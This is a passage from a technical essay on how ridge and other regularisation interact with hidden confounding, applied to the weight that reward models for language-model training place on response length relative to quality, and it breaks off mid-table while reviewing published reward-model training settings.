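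Whether causal learning needs a stronger penalty therefore depends on the sign of ζ. Independent mechanisms make ζ positive whenever there is confounding and the number of features is large. If the hidden causes systematically oppose the effects of the features, the same mathematics implies that causal learning needs a weaker penalty.

### Overfitting and confounding

Janzing arrived at the idea through an analogy between scarce data and hidden common causes, both of which make least squares get the weights wrong. When data are scarce, the noise happens to correlate with the features in the sample. When there are hidden common causes, the unexplained part of the outcome really does correlate with the features, however much data there is. In both cases, the error in the weights is the inverse covariance matrix of the features multiplied by their covariance with the unexplained part of the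 outcome.

Janzing constructed a model in which the analogy is exact. Each hidden cause corresponds to one data point, and its random effects on the features and the outcome correspond to that data point's features and noise. An estimate from unlimited data with 50 such hidden causes then has the same error distribution as an estimate from 50 data points without confounding. Ridge can therefore reduce both kinds of error.

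Cross-validation works against overfitting because the held-out data have new noise. A chance correlation in the training data usually disappears there, and a model that relied on it predicts badly. Held-out data would expose confounding in the same way only if they had new values of M and α, so that the hidden causes affected the features and the outcome differently. Data from the same source have the old values, so a model predicts them better by using the confounded correlations. As the amount of data grows, cross-validation therefore chooses a penalty close to zero, whatever the confounding strength.

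Data from a second source can help. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) describes a method for two environments whose distributions differ, possibly with hidden confounding in both. Its predictors range from the one with the lowest average error across the environments to one determined by the differences between them, and it uses cross-validation to choose among them. Under certain conditions, the predictor determined by the differences has the causal weights. This regularisation differs from ridge because its tuning parameter controls how much the differences between environments count.

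### Testing a penalty based on confounding

For data from a single source, Janzing proposed estimating the confounding strength first and then deriving the penalty from it. His algorithm, ConCorr, fits ordinary least squares and estimates ζ from the fitted weights and the covariance of the features. It multiplies the squared length of the fitted weights by 1 − ζ to estimate the squared length of the causal weights, then chooses λ so that the ridge weights have the estimated length.

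Matching the length of the causal weights does not quite minimise the error. In the example with ζ = 0.25, ConCorr would multiply the weights by 0.87 given the exact value of ζ, which would reduce the causal excess error from 1 to 0.80. The best factor is 0.75, which would reduce the error to 0.75.

Janzing tested the algorithm on simulated data with 30 features, 30 hidden causes and 1,000 data points. He compared each result with the unpenalised fit and with setting all weights to zero. He counted a run as a success if its relative squared error was at least 0.05 below both, and as a failure if it was at least 0.05 above either. He also tried the lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ran a comparison without confounding on 50 data points. The table gives the share of successes, then the share of failures.

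| Data | Method for choosing the penalty | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded, 1,000 data points | ConCorr | 0.69 / 0.08 | 0.55 / 0.13 |
| Confounded, 1,000 data points | cross-validation | 0.08 / 0.56 | 0.15 / 0.54 |
| Unconfounded, 50 data points | ConCorr | 0.63 / 0.11 | 0.61 / 0.16 |
| Unconfounded, 50 data points | cross-validation | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.72 / 0.15 |

The first two rows agree with the theory. Cross-validation did well when overfitting caused most of the error, but penalised too little when confounding did. The simulation drew its weights from the distributions that ConCorr assumes, so the test favoured ConCorr. Janzing also had to run the cross-validation software for more iterations than usual, because its default settings stopped early and penalised more strongly. Ordinary practice may therefore leave in somewhat less confounding than perfectly tuned cross-validation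 would. With confounding and few data points, the cross-validated lasso did about as well as ConCorr, which fits the smaller gap the theory predicts for scarce data.

Janzing tested ConCorr on real data from a device in which a laptop displayed a webcam image of three by three pixels and a light sensor measured the brightness of the screen. The nine pixel values were the features and the brightness was the outcome. A random voltage controlled two small lamps, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor, so it affected both the features and the outcome. Because the experimenters had recorded the voltage, they could include it in a regression to find the causal weights and then leave it out to create confounding. Three of the twelve datasets had no error to correct. ConCorr clearly reduced the error in three of the other nine and did not increase it in any.

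A second test used data on red wine, with 11 ingredients as features and people's taste ratings as the outcome. Alcohol had the largest weight and was correlated with other ingredients, so removing it turned it into a hidden cause. The relative error was then about 0.8 with cross-validation, 0.45 with ConCorr and ridge, and 0.35 with ConCorr and the lasso. These figures depend on the assumptions that the full dataset was almost unconfounded and that alcohol's correlations with the other ingredients came from common causes rather than from alcohol's effects on them.

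Both tests had only one hidden cause, whereas the theory assumes many. Janzing describes this as a heavy violation of the model's assumptions. The algorithm still helped, which is encouraging, but two small tests cannot show how often it would help elsewhere.

Janzing asked anyone quoting the claim that regularisation tempers confounding to include its strong assumptions, and he warned against using it to "blindly infer causal models by strong regularization". A reviewer of his paper objected that the method offers no way to check how much confounding remains after the correction.

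Janzing also gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar for nonlinear models. If many hidden causes affect the outcome linearly and with random weights, a model from a sufficiently simple class is unlikely to do much worse under intervention than on observational data. Such a model cannot fit the complicated pattern that the hidden causes create, so most of the pattern acts as noise. The guarantee depends on unobserved quantities, including the number of hidden causes, so it supports a general preference for simpler models but can't be used to set the size of the penalty.

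### Estimating confounding strength

ConCorr relies on an estimator that Janzing and Schölkopf published in 2018. The estimator uses the fact that, when mechanisms are independent, confounding affects the fitted weights most in directions where the features vary little.

Suppose the features vary independently, half of them with variance 4 and half with variance 0.25. Let θ be the ratio of the typical squared size of the hidden causes' weights α to that of the causal weights β, and suppose θ is 1. The squared causal weights average 1 in both groups. The squared confounding weights average θ divided by the variance, which is 0.25 in the first group and 4 in the second. The squared fitted weights therefore average 1.25 and 5. Without confounding, these two averages would be equal, so θ can be worked out from their difference. Confounding accounts for 4.25 of the total 6.25, so ζ = 0.68.

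If all features were uncorrelated and had the same variance, there would be no such difference, and the method could not estimate ζ. This is also the case in which λ = ζ/(1 − ζ) is the best penalty. Janzing derives a penalty that also works for unequal variances. If the causal and confounding weights follow normal distributions and data are unlimited, the best ridge penalty is θ.

In the example, the penalty is therefore 1. Ridge keeps 80% of each fitted weight in the high-variance group and 20% in the low-variance group, the same as the shares of the squared weights that come from causal effects. Putting ζ = 0.68 into the formula for equal variances would give a penalty of about 2.1, which is too strong. Even a correct estimate of confounding strength can lead to the wrong penalty if the formula doesn't suit the features.

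The estimate also depends on the units of measurement. Measuring length in hundreds of words instead of words changes its variance. Janzing sees no obvious alternative to rescaling when features have different units, but warns against doing it routinely. If the features are uncorrelated, giving each one variance 1 removes the differences in variance that the method relies on.

*A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* (Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues, 2022) identifies a further problem with Janzing and Schölkopf's estimator, which treats the sample covariance matrix as if it were the true one. This is harmless when there are far more data points than features, but if the two grow in proportion, the estimate generally does not converge to the correct value. One of its ingredients, the average inverse variance, is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the number of features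 divided by the number of data points. The factor is only about 1.01 for 4,096 features and 400,000 data points, but it is 2 when there are half as many features as data points.

Their corrected estimator does converge to the correct value, provided that:

- the causal weights and the weights of the hidden causes are independent and normally distributed, with no preferred direction
- there are fewer features than data points, and at least as many hidden causes as features
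- the variances of the features in different directions stay within fixed limits and are not all equal.

Rendsburg and colleagues do not show how quickly the estimate converges, so its accuracy on a given dataset is uncertain. The first condition also cannot be confirmed from the same data. If the features do have larger effects in directions where they vary little, the estimator will wrongly attribute these effects to confounding.

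Other estimators make different assumptions. An earlier one by Janzing and Schölkopf assumes a single hidden cause, and Liu and Chan developed a simpler version of the same idea. Researchers who study treatment effects often use sensitivity analyses instead of estimating confounding. These analyses calculate how strong confounding would have to be to explain away an observed association, and readers then judge whether confounding that strong is plausible.

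Even a perfect estimate of ζ would help little with the question of length. Rendsburg and colleagues point out that having many dimensions makes it possible to estimate a single overall number, but not the individual causal and confounding weights. A developer might learn that a quarter of the fitted signal is confounding without learning whether any of that confounding involves length.

### One strong cause, hidden or measured

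The gap between predictive and causal tuning does not require many weak hidden causes. Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, simulated 400 observations of 80 features, with one hidden cause that affected 30 of them and the outcome. They chose the ridge penalty either by held-out prediction or by using the true causal weights, which are known only in a simulation.

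Choosing the penalty by held-out prediction gave a causal error of about 35, almost the same as using no penalty. Choosing it using the true weights reduced the error to between 7.2 and 0.8, depending on how far the true effects overlapped with the confounded direction. Raykov and colleagues explain that this direction helps predict the outcome, so a model scores better on a prediction test if it keeps it. A penalty aimed at the confounded direction had errors below 0.4 when tuned using the true weights, but about 35 when tuned by held-out prediction.

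These improvements are much larger than the 25% in the earlier example. The researchers made the hidden cause influence the features much more strongly than the other shared sources of variation did. The simulation therefore shows how much confounding can remain after predictive tuning in an unfavourable case, but not how much typically remains.

The theory also assumes that nobody has measured the common causes. If one of them is among the features, shrinkage can introduce the kind of error it is meant to reduce. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) describes this as a well-known problem with flexible regression models. Shrinkage that improves predictions can distort the estimated effect of a treatment correlated with measured variables that also affect the outcome.

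Suppose the data record each user's aim, either exploring a topic or working to a deadline, and this alone explains why long answers have higher ratings. An unpenalised regression with enough data would give the aim its full weight and length a weight of zero. A penalty shrinks the weight on the aim. Length is correlated with the aim, so the penalised regression gives it a positive weight to make up for some of the lost accuracy.

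## How a stronger penalty changes the weight on length relative to quality

The causal risk that Vankadara and colleagues minimise includes every error in the predicted rating, even one that scales every rating by the same factor. Developers rarely need the rating itself. They use a reward model to rank responses and to train a language model, called the policy. Both uses depend on the reward model's weight on length relative to its weight on quality. A stronger penalty can lower this ratio, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much the two features vary and whether they are correlated. The worked examples below use invented numbers and, unless they mention logistic loss, assume squared error and unlimited data.

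### Uncorrelated features with equal variance

When features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, ridge divides every weight by 1 + λ, as in the earlier calculation of the best causal penalty. A stronger penalty therefore doesn't change the weight on length relative to quality.

Reward models use a logistic loss, for which the amount of shrinkage has no such simple formula, but a symmetry argument gives the same result if the features are normally distributed. Let d be the features of response A minus those of response B. Suppose that the components of d are independent and normal with equal variance, and that the chance of choosing A depends on d only through a weighted sum w*·d. The second assumption still holds if there is a hidden cause that is jointly normal with the features, because the hidden cause only changes w* and adds independent noise.

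The best weights point along w* whatever the value of λ, so a stronger penalty only makes them shorter. To see why, suppose some candidate weights have a part along w* and a part u at right angles to it. Replacing u with −u leaves the expected loss unchanged, because the distribution of d is symmetric and the part of d at right angles to w* doesn't affect the choice. The penalty is also unchanged, because the two candidates have equal length. Their average is the part along w*. Since the loss is convex and the ridge penalty is strictly convex, this average has a lower total of loss and penalty than either candidate unless u is zero.

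In real samples, features differ in variance and correlate by chance, so a penalty does change some rankings. Skewed features can also break the symmetry under logistic loss. But neither effect is a reason to expect that length in particular will lose weight.

### Rescaling the reward

A reward with smaller weights might still seem safer, because it puts less pressure on the policy. Developers already have a setting for this pressure. They usually train the policy to maximise

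expected reward − κ·D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and κ sets the price of moving. If R is the expected reward, multiplying the reward by a constant c gives cR − κD = c(R − (κ/c)D). The best policy is then the same as for the original reward with a price of κ/c. Halving every weight is equivalent to doubling κ.

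In the invented reward model from earlier, a correct answer earns 0.8 points and each hundred words earns 0.3. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/κ). At κ = 0.5, being correct multiplies a response's odds by 5.0, and an extra hundred words multiplies them by 1.8. Halving both weights lowers these factors to 2.2 and 1.35, and then lowering κ to 0.25 restores them.

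A stronger penalty can therefore make the policy pad less, but the policy also gains less in correctness, and raising κ would have the same effect. If the developer instead tunes κ until the policy has moved a chosen distance, the effect of the penalty disappears. The scale of the reward doesn't affect which of several responses scores highest, so selecting the highest-scoring one doesn't depend on it either.

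### Features with different variances

Ridge changes rankings when some features vary more than others. The general rule uses principal directions, which are uncorrelated combinations of the features. If the features have variance s along a principal direction, ridge multiplies the fitted weight along that direction by

s / (s + λ)

For preference comparisons, s is the variance of the difference between two responses. When most choices are close to even, the curvature of the logistic loss is about a quarter of s, so the factor is roughly s/(s + 4λ).

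If quality and length are uncorrelated, each is its own principal direction. Suppose the unpenalised weights are 1 for quality and 0.5 for length, and quality has variance 1. At λ = 1, ridge halves the quality weight to 0.5. It shrinks the length weight to four-fifths of its unpenalised value (0.4) if length has variance 4, and to one-fifth (0.1) if length has variance 0.25. The table shows the length weight divided by the quality weight.

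| Variance of length | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.125 |

Ridge shrinks a weight according to the variance of its feature, so this calculation is the same whether the length weight comes from confounding or from a real effect of length.

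The effect of a penalty can depend on the units used for length. If length in the first row of the table is measured in units twice as large, its variance falls to 1 and its unpenalised weight rises to 1, which describes the same reward. A penalty of λ = 1 then halves both weights, so the ratio, converted back to the old units, stays at 0.5. With units four times as large as the original ones, the ratio falls to 0.2. With the same comparisons and the same λ, the penalty can therefore increase, preserve or reduce the reward model's reliance on length relative to quality. In a reward model built on a language model, the units depend on how strongly length affects the network's internal features, which has to be measured because nobody chooses it.

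### Confounding in low-variance directions

Ridge works well against confounding in low-variance directions, where it is concentrated in Janzing's model of many unrelated hidden causes. Even a small covariance with the rating gives a low-variance direction a large weight.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested a related idea inside language models in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They studied linear probes, which are regressions that predict some quantity from a network's internal activations. A probe can predict well from a direction that the network doesn't use, so they changed the activations along the probe's direction and checked whether the network's output changed as it should.

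One experiment used Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people. The researchers gave the model a prompt about one person and replaced the activation along the probe's direction with the value from another person's prompt. They then measured the squared error between the decade the model predicted and the second person's decade of birth. The error was 13.7 with an unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the best ridge penalty. A method that searched directly for the most effective direction reached 6.4.

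The features had a variance of only 0.021 along the unpenalised probe's direction. At the best penalty, which was 1.25 on the scale used here, a principal direction with that variance would keep less than 2% of its weight. Interventions worked better as the penalty increased up to a point, and then worse.

Emneby and colleagues also tested a small transformer on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, which removed sampling noise. Ridge reduced the error after intervention from 0.214 to 0.002. This supports Janzing's view that a penalty can be useful for reasons other than scarce data. But the experiments test which directions a network uses, not which features of a response improve it, and the researchers chose the penalty by its effect under intervention. They measured prediction error on the data they had used for fitting, which always favours the unpenalised probe, so their results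 don't show what held-out tuning would have chosen. They also caution that their theory explains why unpenalised probes go wrong but does not guarantee that penalised ones find the right direction.

### Confounding in high-variance directions

A few strong hidden causes have the opposite effect. Suppose a user's aim influences length, detail, formatting and tone. These features then vary together, which creates a high-variance direction. The confounding lies along this direction, where ridge shrinks coefficients least.

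For example, suppose one hidden cause with variance 1 adds equally to 100 features, each of which also has independent variation with variance 1. The shared direction has variance 101, and every other direction has variance 1. If the hidden cause also raises the rating by one point per unit, confounding adds a weight of about 0.01 to every feature. At λ = 1, ridge keeps 99% of this confounded part but removes about half of a single feature's real effect, which lies almost entirely in the other directions. The penalty therefore makes the fitted weights more confounded relative to their causal part.

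Spectral deconfounding is designed for this situation. In *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018) assume that only a few features have real effects, while each hidden cause affects many features. The fitted weights are then the sum of a sparse causal part with a few large entries and a dense confounding part with many tiny ones.

Their method transforms the data so that high-variance directions count for less, then fits a lasso. Each principal direction of the feature table has a singular value, which measures how much the sample varies along that direction. The version they recommend, the Trim transform, lowers every singular value above the median to the median. The method applies the same transformation to the outcomes, so a true linear relation between features and outcome still holds afterwards.

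Trimming alone doesn't remove confounding. With more data points than features, an unpenalised fit gives the same weights before and after trimming. But trimming changes the trade-off that the lasso makes. Before trimming, leaving out the tiny confounding weights reduces accuracy a lot, because together they explain much of the variation in the shared direction. After trimming, leaving them out reduces accuracy only a little, so the lasso can set them to zero while keeping the few large causal weights.

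Ćevid and colleagues compare this with three earlier methods:

- PCA adjustment sets the largest singular values to zero. It works well when the user removes as many directions as there are hidden causes, but this number is often hard to estimate.
- Lava fits a sparse and a dense set of weights together, with a lasso penalty on the sparse set and a ridge penalty on the dense one. The dense set absorbs the confounding, and the effect on the singular values is close to trimming.
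- The Puffer transform makes all singular values equal, which amplifies noise when there are about as many features as data points.

For suitable transformations, they prove that the error in the causal weights shrinks at the same rate as the lasso's would without confounding. In simulations with 200 data points, 600 features and six hidden causes, confounding severely affected the plain lasso, while Trim and Lava did well. Trim and Lava also did about as well as the lasso when there was no confounding. They also rotated the confounding weights into random directions, the kind of confounding Vankadara and colleagues assume. The plain lasso then did much better, and PCA adjustment did consistently worse than Trim or Lava.

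A test on real data used the activity of 14,713 genes in 491 muscle samples, with 65 measured variables standing in for hidden causes. The researchers compared the genes each method selected before and after they removed the influence of these variables. The selections changed less with Trim and Lava than with the lasso, which suggests that Trim and Lava are less sensitive to confounding, although the true causal weights were unknown.

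Ćevid and colleagues also observed that cross-validation tends to choose a lasso penalty that is too small for recovering the causal weights. This did little harm to Trim or Lava but substantially affected the Puffer transform. Changing which directions in the data influence the fit can therefore matter more than finding the right λ.

The assumptions behind this may not hold for reward models. The proof requires sparse causal weights, whereas a language model may spread quality over thousands of internal features. Its full guarantee also holds only with at least as many features as data points. Otherwise, some error remains however much data there is, although it shrinks as the hidden causes affect more features. If a hidden cause affects length but no other feature, all the confounding falls on the length weight, and trimming cannot separate it from a real effect of length.

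*Spectral Deconfounding for High-Dimensional Sparse Additive Models* (2023) extends the method from weighted sums to sums of nonlinear functions, one for each feature. Such a function could represent a benefit from length that rises and then falls, but the extension still assumes that hidden causes affect many features.

Janzing's model and spectral deconfounding thus lead to opposite treatments of the same directions. Ridge is suitable when many unrelated hidden causes concentrate confounding in low-variance directions, and trimming is suitable when a few shared causes concentrate it in high-variance directions. A developer can't tell from held-out accuracy which case applies, because the held-out comparisons have the same hidden causes.

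### Leakage from quality to length

A penalty can also make a reward model rely on length when it wouldn't without the penalty. This happened in the earlier example where the user's aim was recorded, and it happens in the same way when the features fully measure quality and length is only correlated with it.

Let quality and length both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the true weights be 1 and 0. Ridge with λ = 1 changes them to 0.467 and 0.133. The principal directions show why. The sum of quality and length has higher variance than their difference: scaled to unit length, the two directions have variances of 1.5 and 0.5. Ridge keeps 60% of the weight along the sum and 33% of the weight along the difference. The original weights can be written as

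(1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)

where the two halves cancel for length. After shrinkage, the expression becomes 0.3(1, 1) + 0.167(1, −1), and they no longer cancel.

The change affects rankings. Without a penalty, no amount of extra length can make up for lower quality. At λ = 1, an extra 3.5 units of length raise the reward as much as one extra unit of quality. A developer who responded to this reliance on length with a stronger ridge penalty would increase it.

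### Measuring reliance on a spurious feature

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses leakage with many features. It divides each input into core features, which, along with random noise, determine the label, and spurious features, which are correlated with the core features but have no effect on the label. In a photo of a boat, the boat is the core feature and the blue background is spurious.

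Their measure C works like an exchange of backgrounds. Take a photo with its label, keep the background, and replace the boat with an object from an unrelated photo. C is the covariance between the model's output for this new image and the label of the original photo. The new object carries no information about the original label, so any covariance has to come from the background. In a linear model, C is the sum over all spurious features of

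weight × covariance with the label

In the example with quality and length at λ = 1, C is 0.133 × 0.5 = 0.067.

Without a penalty, the expected value of C over the label noise is zero, and with much more data than features C itself is close to zero. With a penalty, Bombari and Mondelli prove that C is close to the value it would have with unlimited data and a somewhat stronger penalty τ:

τ = λ / (1 − k/n)

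Here n is the number of data points, and k is the sum of s/(s + τ) over all principal directions, which is roughly the number of directions the fit still uses. Limited data therefore increases leakage in the same way as a larger λ.

They also derive upper bounds on C. One grows with the largest variance of the spurious features in any direction, which they connect with simplicity. For example, a plain background affects many pixels in the same way, so most of its variation lies in a few strong directions. The bound also grows as the spurious features become easier to predict from the core features. Length is a single number and often correlates with quality, so it could easily meet both conditions, provided its variance is high compared with that of other features.

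### The penalty that predicts best

Bombari and Mondelli's Proposition 5.3 connects leakage with tuning when there are fewer features than data points. The expected test loss falls as λ first increases from zero, and eventually rises again. If the core features are also uncorrelated with one another and have variance 1, C is never negative and rises with λ at least up to some value λ_C.

A further condition ensures that the penalty with the lowest test loss is no larger than λ_C:

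p/n ≤ (s_min/4) · min(1, (2·s_max/σ²) / (s_max/s_min + 1)²)

where p is the total number of features, s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest variances along any principal direction, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. When all these conditions hold, the penalty that predicts best lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. Slightly less regularisation would then reduce the reliance on spurious features, at a small cost in test loss.

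Suppose the features come in many pairs like quality and length above, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The variances along the principal directions are then 1.5 and 0.5. If the noise is as large as the signal, the condition requires about 43 data points per feature, or about 175,000 for 4,096 features. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the result could hold with less data. The proof covers squared error and normally distributed features, and the authors extend the underlying formulas to somewhat more general data.

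This result reverses the advice that tuning for prediction leaves the penalty too weak. The two theories are compatible because they assume different causes and measure different things. If the features include everything that affects both length and ratings, there is no hidden common cause, so ζ is zero and the same penalty is best for both causal and statistical risk. That penalty minimises total error by allowing some leakage to reduce noise. A developer who cares about reliance on length would choose a weaker penalty.

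### Very large penalties

C falls again when λ is very large, because all the weights approach zero and the model's output barely varies. This drop doesn't mean the model relies less on the spurious feature. The table continues the example with true weights of 1 and 0 and a correlation of 0.5.

| λ | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Length relative to quality | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
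| 0.1 | 0.885 | 0.052 | 0.06 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0.29 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.041 | 0.47 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

C is largest at λ = 0.87, but the ratio of the weight on length to the weight on quality keeps rising towards 0.5, the correlation between the two features. Between λ = 1 and λ = 10, C falls by about two-thirds while the ratio rises by more than half. Rankings depend on the ratio, so a falling C could mislead a developer who used it to audit a reward model. Dividing C by the standard deviation of the output, calculated with the two features drawn independently, corrects for the output's shrinking scale. This corrected value rises from 0.14 at λ = 1 to 0.21 at λ = 10.

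### Experiments with images

Bombari and Mondelli tested the theory on two image datasets. One of them, Color-MNIST, contains handwritten zeros and ones. Most zeros are blue and most ones are red, so colour helps to predict the digit. With linear regression, C was close to zero at small penalties, rose until λ was about 10, and then fell. For simulated normal data, C peaked at a λ of about 1. In both cases, increasing the penalty over a range around λ = 0.1 reduced the test loss and increased C.

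The other dataset contained 10,000 photos of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The researchers treated the central square of each photo as the core and the border as spurious. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the border, which made its variation less concentrated in a few directions. At a fixed penalty of λ = 1, C was higher and test loss was lower when the border had less noise. The border helped predict the label because the test photos had the same association between object and background. When the researchers paired borders with unrelated objects, models with higher C had higher error.

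These photos don't follow the linear model, and the central square only approximates the part of the photo that determines the label. The direction of the trade-off still matches the theory. The results can't be used to estimate how much weight a reward model puts on length, because cropping can't separate quality from length.

### Random features as a hidden penalty

The researchers also trained small neural networks on both datasets, and C stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty. To explain this, they studied random-features models. Such a model passes the input through a layer of fixed random weights and a nonlinear function, and training adjusts only the weights on the results. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough random features, it makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression on the original inputs with the ridge penalty

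λ_eff = ρ·p/n + a·λ

Here p is the number of original inputs, n is the number of data points, and ρ is the strength of the nonlinear part of the function relative to its linear part. The factor a is small when the model has many more random features than inputs. The term without λ is positive for any nonlinear function that the theorem covers, so the model behaves as if it had a penalty even when the developer sets λ to zero.

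In a simulation with 800 inputs, 2,000 data points and no explicit penalty, the network's tanh function led to a hidden penalty of about 0.05 and clear leakage. Replacing tanh with a function much closer to linear, while keeping the same inputs and data, reduced the hidden penalty to about 0.005 and left almost no leakage.

The proof requires many more random features than data points, and the number of data points must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The hidden penalty shrinks with more data, and would be only about 0.001 if the formula held for 4,096 inputs and 400,000 data points, with ρ at 0.1 as for tanh. The theory also keeps the model's internal features fixed, whereas training a reward model usually changes them. Still, the result shows that λ = 0 is not necessarily a leakage-free baseline.

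### When a uniform penalty lowers reliance on length

Emneby and colleagues point out that as λ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the features' covariances with the rating. With two features, the ratio of length's weight to quality's moves steadily from its unpenalised value towards the ratio of their covariances. A penalty therefore lowers the relative weight on length if the covariance ratio is smaller than the unpenalised weight ratio. This condition covers all these examples.

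Let q and ℓ be the unpenalised weights on quality and length, both positive, let s_Q and s_L be the variances of the two features, and let c be their covariance, which is zero or positive. The condition is then

s_Q − s_L > c·(q/ℓ − ℓ/q)

λ does not appear, so a stronger penalty can't reverse the direction of the change. If a weak penalty raises the relative weight on length, a strong one raises it further.

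When quality and length are uncorrelated, c is zero and the penalty lowers the weight on length relative to quality only if length varies less than quality. If they are positively correlated and quality has the larger weight, length must vary even less for the penalty to have this effect. Suppose the unpenalised weights are 1 for quality and 0.5 for length, the correlation is 0.5, and quality has a variance of 1. If length has a variance of 0.25, a penalty of λ = 1 lowers the ratio of length's weight to quality's from 0.5 to 0.36. If length has a variance of 0.64, the same penalty raises the ratio to 0.57, although length still varies less than quality. When the variances are equal and the correlation is positive, a penalty lowers the ratio only if length already has more weight than quality.

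A lower ratio also isn't necessarily better. If longer answers contain useful information and the correct ratio is 0.45, reducing the ratio from 0.5 to 0.36 takes it from 0.05 too high to 0.09 too low. To choose λ for this purpose, a developer would need to know the correct ratio as well as the variances, and they can't determine the correct ratio from ratings alone.

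## How reward models are regularised and selected in practice

The argument's third premise is that developers tune reward models for prediction. In the theory, they do so by choosing λ, but in published training recipes they mostly vary the learning rate (the size of each training step), the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the data themselves. Some reports don't mention weight decay, the setting closest to a ridge penalty.

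### Reported training settings

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. During development, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used batches of 256 comparisons and a learning rate that depended on model size. For the final runs, they switched to batches of 10,240 and a single learning rate, both taken from another project. Performance stayed the same, and the change reduced computation by about 35%.

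The other project, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its comparisons came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the answer with more net votes counted as the preferred one.

The Allen Institute for AI trained 120 reward models while developing the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), varying the starting model, the data, the learning rate and the number of epochs. One dataset had 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, another had 80,000 from an earlier Skywork project, and some reward models used both.

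In a more recent experiment, reported in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Any weight the larger model gives to length therefore counts as correct.

| | Comparisons | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, final runs | 26 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | not reported |
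| Malik and colleagues | 80,000 to 350,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 to 3 | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Aouad and colleagues | up to 300,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.001 |

Small learning rates and few epochs were already normal in 2024. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports training the first Skywork models for two epochs on 80,000 comparisons, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the 27-billion-parameter model.

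### How much weight decay shrinks the weights

Common versions of the AdamW optimiser multiply weight decay by the learning rate, as *Power Lines* (2025) points out. If WorldPM used such a version, its weight decay of 0.1 and learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ shrank the weights by 0.00003% per step, or about 0.05% over the 1,536 steps of training. At this rate, shrinking a weight to 37% of its original size would take more than three million steps. The same calculation for the experiment by Aouad and colleagues gives a shrinkage of 0.0005% over 500 steps.

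Fitting the comparisons changes the weights far more than weight decay does. Adam-type optimisers move each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Over WorldPM's training, fitting the data could therefore move a weight of 0.02 by up to about 0.005, while weight decay would reduce it by only 0.00001.

Liu and colleagues don't report their weight decay, but this matters little because even a value of 0.1 would have shrunk the weights by less than 0.1% over about 2,500 steps. A developer who doubled the weight decay in any of these recipes to fix a length problem would get almost the same reward model.

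The learning rate and the number of steps limit how closely reward models fit the data. Wu and colleagues showed that a shorter run of gradient descent starting from zero resembles a stronger ridge penalty. Their formula can't convert a reward model's learning rate and step count into a value of λ, the strength of that penalty, because fine-tuning starts from a pretrained language model and usually relies on Adam.

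### Settings chosen on held-out data

WorldPM includes the clearest case of tuning for prediction. After the main training run, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three preference datasets with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. They trained for at least two epochs and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. Those comparisons would share any confounding in the training data.

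Choosing by loss can end training earlier than choosing by accuracy. Suppose a reward model orders 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and the two scores in every pair differ by the same amount. Its loss is lowest, at 0.61, when that difference is 0.85. If further training increases the difference to 3, the loss rises to 0.95 although accuracy hasn't changed.

Aouad and colleagues also used held-out loss to choose between two learning rates. But they used the larger model's scores, which they treated as ground truth, to choose how strongly to optimise against each reward model. A developer who has only human comparisons can't do this.

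Liu and colleagues used accuracy to select reward models at an intermediate stage. Language models labelled the training comparisons, and people labelled a validation set, often with help from search engines and language models. In each of eight rounds, the researchers kept the version of the reward model that was most accurate on the human labels, then searched for new training comparisons similar to the ones it got wrong.

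The selected version then influenced the final training data. In one filter, comparisons could stay in the dataset without a new label if this version agreed with the recorded preference, while language models reviewed the others. If the reward model gave length too much weight, this filter would pass too many comparisons in which the longer response had won. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the filtering process had kept and 92% of those it had reversed, but these overall figures don't show whether its mistakes favoured longer responses.

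### Settings chosen by benchmark score

For each combination of starting model and data, Malik and colleagues report the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench 2. Each item has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so guessing would score 25% on most of the benchmark. The table shows the scores for one starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained on the GPT-4o labels.

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
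|---|---|---|---|
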